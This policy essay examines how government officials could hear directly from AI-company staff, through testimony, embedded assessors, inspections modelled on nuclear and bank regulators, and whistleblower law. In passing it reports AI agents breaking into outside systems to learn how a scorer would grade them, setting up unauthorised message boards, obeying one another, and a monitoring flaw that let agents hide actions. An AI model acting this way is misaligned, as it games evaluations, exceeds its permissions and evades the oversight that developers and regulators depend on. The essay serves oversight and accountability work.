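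In a more recent example, the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, told staff in the spring of 2026 that they could use three chat tools, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. By late September, the sergeant at arms had not authorized any of the more advanced tools that let an AI agent carry out tasks on a computer by itself, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). An aide who has only used chat tools could easily miss why it matters that an agent changed its own permissions.

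Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that security is often a pretext, since large firms use these tools with sensitive customer data. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute took the danger of leaks more seriously, but thought the delay had more to do with incentives, because the sergeant at arms gets blamed if something goes wrong. Keeping agents away from Senate files seems reasonable after a summer in which agents from two leading developers broke into other organizations' systems. But staff could learn a lot by using one on a separate laptop that holds no Senate data. They could also bring a government tester to their briefings.

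### What insiders have told officials in public

Public statements make clear who is speaking and to whom, but they also reveal to the company what its critics know. Their value to officials depends on whether they contain anything company leaders had not already said.

The 2024 hearing did produce new information. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously. An investigator could check Saunders's claim against the company's records. Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate when he testified earlier that OpenAI tests extensively and consults outside experts before every release. She thought the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that the real questions were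 how much testing was enough and who decided. She said of the industry in general that a safety team might help design a product from the start or receive it a couple of weeks before launch.

Other warnings at the hearing were less new. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, argued that many insiders took the prospect of human-level AI far more seriously than policymakers did. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Senators who doubted him could now hear that staff shared the concern. All four witnesses had left the companies they described, so their knowledge was going out of date.

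"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement asking for US support to develop ways of pacing AI, came from people who still worked in the industry. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,273 verified names two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

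If employees will sign whatever their chief executive signs, their signatures tell officials nothing more than his does. Officials learned from the statement mainly that agreement was wide, even between bitter rivals. The statement was also cautious. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The statement may be most useful to officials as a list of over a thousand verified insiders they could call, though the companies have the same list.

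Staff letters are more informative when they oppose management's position. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Officials who had spoken only to the negotiators might not have known how many staff objected.

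Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people. His posts had an audience of more than 100 million overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. AI executives had already voiced Coxon's fear of human extinction, but he added the claim that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He named nobody, so to check the claim, officials would have to get executives and senior researchers to talk to them privately.

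Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He had been at the company for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He is a more credible witness because he volunteered a fact that weakened his case and had no Anthropic shares to protect. He is also a limited source on what goes wrong inside Anthropic, because he was there briefly and did not see it make such a compromise.

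Evan Hubinger's reply may have been more useful to officials. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The percentage is a personal guess, but someone in his job should know whether Anthropic has a plan, and officials could ask him what is missing.

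On 5 October, the New York City Council heard from Coxon and two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, and from four company representatives. Anthropic sent the head of its red team, which tests models for dangers, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan reported in *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). The company witnesses testified under oath, but they could only tell the council what they knew. When asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved and did not know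 whether that was the reason, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's answer was probably honest, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate that risk. A technical adviser might have suggested asking Anthropic's red-team leader how many times in the past month a model had acted outside its instructions, and whether the company had told any government about each case.

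The former insiders mostly repeated warnings they had already made in public, so the council heard little about any particular model. Around the time of the hearing, Menin invited current or former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", Chen reported, and the council may learn more that way. An engineer considering the invitation will want to know who would read her message and whether any of them could understand it.

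### Whether direct talks make companies less candid

If staff can take what they hear at work to the government, managers may write less down and tell fewer people. Managers have a reason to do this even if their staff are very loyal. Suppose a manager sends a frank memo about a model's risks to 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the manager sends it to only ten people, that chance falls to about 10%.

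One of the other 90 might have spotted a mistake in the memo. Fewer written records would also weaken the company's own reports and leave inspectors less to find, so officials could end up knowing less than before. This seems to me the most serious objection to direct conversations, though it is hard to tell how often officials lose information this way.

Some of the harm also happens when officials have no direct channel to technical staff. Mitchell testified in 2024 that companies usually left their responsible AI staff out of the room when they made critical decisions about a technology.

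Managers can't stop all record-keeping, because engineers need logs and test results to build the models. The records most at risk are frank opinions, such as a message from an evaluator who thinks a model isn't ready for release. Officials will therefore do less damage by asking insiders about tests and events than by asking what colleagues said in a meeting.

Saunders and other current and former AI company employees proposed a compromise in a 2024 open letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should raise concerns through it first. Until such a process exists, they wanted to remain free to report their concerns to the public. The process would send concerns to regulators and an independent expert organization as well as the company's board, so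 managers could not use it to keep a problem inside the company.

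## Interviews and inspections that a company cannot steer

Officials who ask staff to come forward hear only from people willing to take a risk. With a legal right to question staff, officials can hear from everyone else too, and managers can no longer infer from a meeting that an employee chose to speak. If a manager asks an engineer why she met the inspector, she can truthfully say that the law required her to answer and that lying to a federal official is a crime.

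### Hiding one speaker among fifty

Suppose a team of 50 people works on a model, and an official invites anyone with concerns to meet him. Five accept, and a colleague notices. When the official later asks the company an awkward question, management suspects those five and sees about a one-in-five chance that any one of them was the source. If the official had met all 50, that chance would be one in fifty, and the meetings wouldn't have singled anyone out.

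The interviews also have to be the same length. If 49 people come out after ten minutes and one comes out after an hour, management knows whom to suspect. So the official books half an hour for each person and uses all of it, even with people who have nothing to report. Anyone with more to tell can arrange to call him later. He asks everybody the same main questions, because people discuss their interviews afterwards. He doesn't let a manager or company lawyer sit in.

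Fifty such interviews take 25 hours. Interviewing a random sample takes less time and protects people almost as well, provided the official draws the names himself from a complete staff list. If three of the 50 know about a hidden incident, ten random interviews have about a 50% chance of including at least one of them, and twenty have about a 79% chance. But equal interviews can't hide the source of a fact that only three people knew. To protect that source, the official needs a document he could have found without their help.

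Even when an official can compel an interview, a reluctant witness may answer only the questions she is asked. The official can partly make up for this by ending every interview with an open question, such as "What should I have asked you?"

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. Organization charts show how the company means to govern itself, and internal reports describe its procedures, but interviews can reveal whether anyone follows them. The cheapest version of the proposed review leaves out interviews, and the next version includes them. The paper cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management, but it also warns that staff may censor themselves.

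*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder case, in which a state is determined to hide a violation. It lists interviews as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside whistleblower programs, intelligence work and three kinds of monitoring of AI chips. Interviewers look for inconsistencies to investigate further, such as two engineers separately giving different start dates for the same training run. Interviews need no new technology, unlike most of the chip monitoring, but nobody knows how well they would work against accomplices who lie skillfully. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

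An AI company should be easier to question than a hostile state, because most of its staff are not conspirators. Interviews also work better when the official already has some of the logs, because a witness who wants to lie has to guess which ones the official has.

### Inspectors who work at the nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Each site normally has at least two of these resident inspectors, who work there full time.

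The access rule for resident nuclear inspectors (10 C.F.R. § 50.70) has long required plant operators to open their records, premises and activities to inspection. Once resident inspectors have passed the identity and safety checks, the operator must let them in immediately and give them the same access as regular plant employees. It must also give them a free office where nobody can see them or overhear their conversations. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

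Companion rules let inspectors talk privately with workers about radiation protection and other matters covered by the plant's license, and let any worker privately report a suspected violation to them. Workers can decline to talk, but the NRC can also issue subpoenas. When a resident inspector chats with dozens of people a week, a worker who raises a serious concern is less likely to stand out.

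The NRC tries to stop resident inspectors from growing too close to the plant they inspect. It has limited their stay at one site to about seven years, barred them from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and sent supervisors and specialist teams to make their own assessments of the same plant.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the site. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known about the acid deposits but had not recognized how serious they were.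 The operator had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million in a deal that deferred its prosecution for false statements.

The inspectors could go anywhere and ask anyone, so more access would not have helped much. They needed to know what the deposits meant. An assessor inside an AI company could just as easily fail to recognize an important log.

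### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank examiners have even stronger powers to ask questions. Under a federal statute (12 U.S.C. § 481), an examiner of a national bank may look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. At the largest banks, teams from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and from the Federal Reserve have worked year-round, often in the banks' offices.

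The agencies typically rotate lead examiners about every five years. A senior examiner who leaves must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank he recently oversaw.

Even so, examiners have missed serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on bets placed by its Chief Investment Office, although dozens of examiners worked inside the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had not told the OCC when the portfolio behind the losses grew tenfold in 2011, and had left data about it out of routine reports. The examiners relied on those reports to decide where to look, so the omissions drew their attention away from the portfolio.

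The failure at Wells Fargo is the most instructive for designing a direct channel. By January 2010, OCC examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. They raised this with the executive in charge of the branches, who said the number was high because the bank encouraged people to complain. The examiners had the power to question people much further down, but they accepted the executive's explanation. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC found no evidence that examiners had then made the bank investigate the cause. Employees went on to open possibly millions of accounts without customers' authorization.

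Some examiners also become too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a study from David Beim, a finance professor, who described a culture in which staff hesitated to speak up and deferred to the banks. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. She later released secret recordings of meetings with her colleagues and claimed she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Her case suggests that an AI inspectorate would need to protect dissenters on its own staff as well as those at the companies.

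### What the law and the accord provide for AI

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

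Neither article expressly lets the Commission question an individual engineer. The demand goes to the company, whose lawyers can write the reply. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, letting officials who inspect a very large online platform ask any member of staff to explain facts and documents. The Commission can punish an AI company for a false official report and can test its model, but these articles give it no comparable right to question the people who built the model.

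From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Each company will still choose its own auditor.

The White House accord is vaguer. It calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), which leaves open whether the outsider will speak to technical staff. NPR also found that, without uniform rules, evaluators face conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies.

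### Six days at OpenAI

Embedded assessors are the closest thing in AI to resident inspectors, although the company invites them and they don't work for the government. The first trial took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, the research organization that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about.

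The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was a harder test, because OpenAI was under public scrutiny and had more to lose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had conducted its own investigation of the breach.

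OpenAI planned for the team to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. In that time it gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They eventually read about 1,300 transcripts, more than four times as many as they had received in the two planned days.

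They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly either, but they could ask for more data and often got it. The transcripts were so long that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and, they admitted, might have deceived them. Their main conclusion was that the agents under investigation had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work, rather than to steal the answers.

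The investigators asked to speak with researchers who were looking into the incident, and interviewed nine of them in some depth. Several said the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might help explain why they obeyed one another. Both points fell outside the agreed scope, so the investigators could report them but had no mandate to find out, for example, who first noticed the message boards.

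OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, apart from a high-level account of the terms. The investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. An inspector whom a company can't turn away has much less reason for this concern.

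METR and Redwood Research, whose researcher had joined the investigation, also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

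### How far the companies have kept their pledges

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", wording close to that of the NRC's rule for resident inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the technical case for such access. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the incident arose much earlier in development.

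Anthropic has gone further so far. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data or model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the cut.

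Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right about the numbers, although METR found vulnerabilities in March with one person. More importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

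Anthropic's other assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, is a more questionable choice. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

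OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what staff tell it |
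| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Officials will get the public version unless someone chooses to give them more.

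Apollo's terms matter most for direct channels because they govern conversations with staff. Apollo's six-person team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a concern about her own managers would therefore reveal herself to the company by approaching an assessor, which is worse than being one of five volunteers.

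Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, and Apollo could check a log to see whether the monitor was off. But if the engineer says that a manager ignored a warning she gave in a hallway, there may be no record for Apollo to check.

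Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the program a retreat from Altman's promise.

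EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. But Apollo did secure the right to explain its limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. If Apollo reports in the spring that it couldn't answer its main question, officials will learn which access to demand.

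None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. A government would most want to interview staff about this question. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of an incident requires, among other things, interviews with staff, full transcripts and the ability to run the models.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

AI companies worry that assessors will take their secrets to competitors, Reuters has reported. An assessor who works in the office may overhear plans unrelated to safety, and a few technical ideas can be worth a great deal. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a rival. Assessors at OpenAI worked on company devices that never left the building, CNA reported.

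Working on-site can be safer than sending sensitive files to an outsider's computer. But OpenAI also had staff accompany the assessors, and an escort learns who they meet. A company could escort visitors to an interview room and record every file they open while leaving the conversations private.

Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That seems modest for two decades, though companies may not notice or report every leak. Their main example, the theft of Capital One's data, is a poor fit. Prosecutors described a former Amazon engineer who scanned the internet for badly configured accounts years after leaving, whereas Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon insider who found the weakness during a compliance review.

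Government inspectors may pose less risk to trade secrets than private assessors in one respect, because a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization commits a crime. Companies also fear that an assessor's notes will end up in court, and California has sued OpenAI over its agents' behavior, according to ITPro. Banking law addresses part of this problem by letting a bank give its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Congress could extend the same protection to AI companies, which would remove one of their better reasons for refusing access.

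Half-hour interviews take little staff time, but technical investigations require far more resources. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in six days, and the engineers who answered their questions were busy cleaning up after the breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a company liaison to save time, though a liaison who schedules every interview would know who attended.

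Nuclear plants and national banks pay for their supervision through fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors. AI companies could pay for their supervision the same way.

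## Which disclosures existing law protects

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none unless a law forbids that reason. (Montana is the exception and generally requires good cause.) An engineer fired for phoning a government tester therefore has to find a law that covers the call.

Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time rather than through a general federal law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Separate statutes protect railroad workers and people who pack and transport food. AI workers have no such statute, though a pending bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create one. Courts in most states also let employees sue if their dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, but the results are hard to predict.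 California's courts look for a policy that already appears in a constitution, statute or regulation, while New York's highest court has declined to recognize such claims at all.

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what that person may disclose, whom she may tell, and what she can recover if her employer punishes her. A whistleblower who correctly identifies a danger can still lose her case if she tells the wrong office, or if the law doesn't cover her or that kind of problem.

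### California

California's law matters most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, even if she turns out to be wrong. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), she may tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law also protects people whom the employer only suspects of reporting, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*.

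If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard is demanding, but the civil penalty is much less of a deterrent. It is capped at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two large gaps in section 1102.5 as it applies to AI. The section doesn't cover independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack and evaluate their models, or reports of dangers that break no law. It also lets employers act against staff who reveal trade secrets. A 2016 federal law partly offsets this by giving immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report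 or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer if she can describe it without revealing how the model works.

SB 53, California's frontier safety law, came into force on 1 January 2026 and gives staff more violations to report. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An employee in any job who reasonably believes her company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5.

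SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The theft of a model's weights can count as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, the law might cover only part of the safety team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the definition as too narrow. A court may have to settle the question, but only after an employee has lost her job.

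The danger must also be enormous. It has to result from a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
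- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that endangers exactly 50 people does not meet SB 53's standard, nor does one that could cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, nor does a cyberattack of any size if a human directs it. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Institute for Law & AI gave another example of a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build and use conventional explosives. The final law would also leave out that danger.

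The threshold matters most for early warnings. OpenAI's models had reportedly been setting up unauthorized message boards since May, and officials would have liked to know about them before July. But an employee who saw the boards then could hardly have claimed that they threatened more than 50 lives, and setting them up broke no obvious law. California law would probably not have protected her if she had called CAISI.

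SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes a warning to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It doesn't define "federal authority". CAISI probably qualifies, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that a member of Congress does. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency. If the company has broken no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on the warning.

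Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation, and it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, though it can leave out any officer or director the report accuses. This could get a warning past a manager who would rather ignore it. But nothing stops the company from trying to work out who wrote the report, which may be easy if only a dozen people can use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law forbids the company to punish her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief.

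SB 53's remedies are better than its definitions. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who wins can recover her legal fees, and the company faces the same burden of proof as under section 1102.5. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would scare other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee whose shares vest monthly could gain more from a quick reinstatement order than from damages several years later.

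### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, often described as the counterpart to SB 53, contains no whistleblower protection. The text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention retaliation. The original bill protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks. Lawmakers removed that part, and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said the state's labor law already covered most or all of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

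New York's Labor Law section 740 protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She doesn't need to prove that a law was broken or estimate how many people would die. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* shows that the law also covers former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. Covered workers may report their concerns to any federal, state or local agency, or to a member of Congress or a member's staff.

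Until January 2022, New York protected employees only if they could prove an actual violation of law that also created a danger, as the state's Appellate Division held in *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003).

Unlike California, New York requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor would conceal the problem, would destroy evidence, or already knows and won't act. These exceptions are generous, but she may have to defend her choice in court. If her employer retaliates, she has two years to sue. A jury can hear the case, and the court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful violations, punitive damages. If her claim was baseless, the court can make her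 pay the company's legal fees.

With the deleted section, New York mainly lost reporting mechanisms, such as an anonymous channel designed for AI staff. The RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly. From 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that breaks its framework will also break New York law, and section 740 will cover reports of the violation.

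Illinois has a law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of SB 53's protections, including the covered employees and the threshold of more than 50 people. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protected any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger". An Illinois researcher reporting a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking will usually be better protected under that general law than under SB 315.

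SB 315 also leaves out two of SB 53's best remedies, the special burden of proof and the quick court orders. It creates no private right to sue, so an employee would have to bring her case under the general law. Its exemption of covered employees' reports from public records requests also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The exemption refers to reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably correct the error.

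A state's employment law generally protects people who work there, so a researcher in New York would have much better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who found the same danger. General laws may also last longer than AI-specific ones. The draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but would not block laws of general applicability, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

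### Federal contractors and misled investors

Federal law protects employees of government contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. This might protect staff at AI companies that sell to the government. In 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The main statute lists several things an employee may report, including a violation of law related to a federal contract and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to GovInfo's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*. The danger item is the only one that doesn't mention a federal contract, grant or funds. A similar law for Defense Department and NASA contractors lists danger in a separate paragraph. Read literally, these laws could protect an engineer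 who reports a dangerous model if her company has any federal contract, even if the government hasn't bought that model.

A court might not read them so literally. *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a guide from the Small Business Administration, describes the main statute as protecting disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract". On that reading, the statute wouldn't protect a disclosure about a danger in a research model unrelated to a grant or contract. The literal reading seems better, since Congress tied the other items to government business and could easily have done the same for danger. But an engineer who relied on it without consulting a lawyer would be taking a serious risk.

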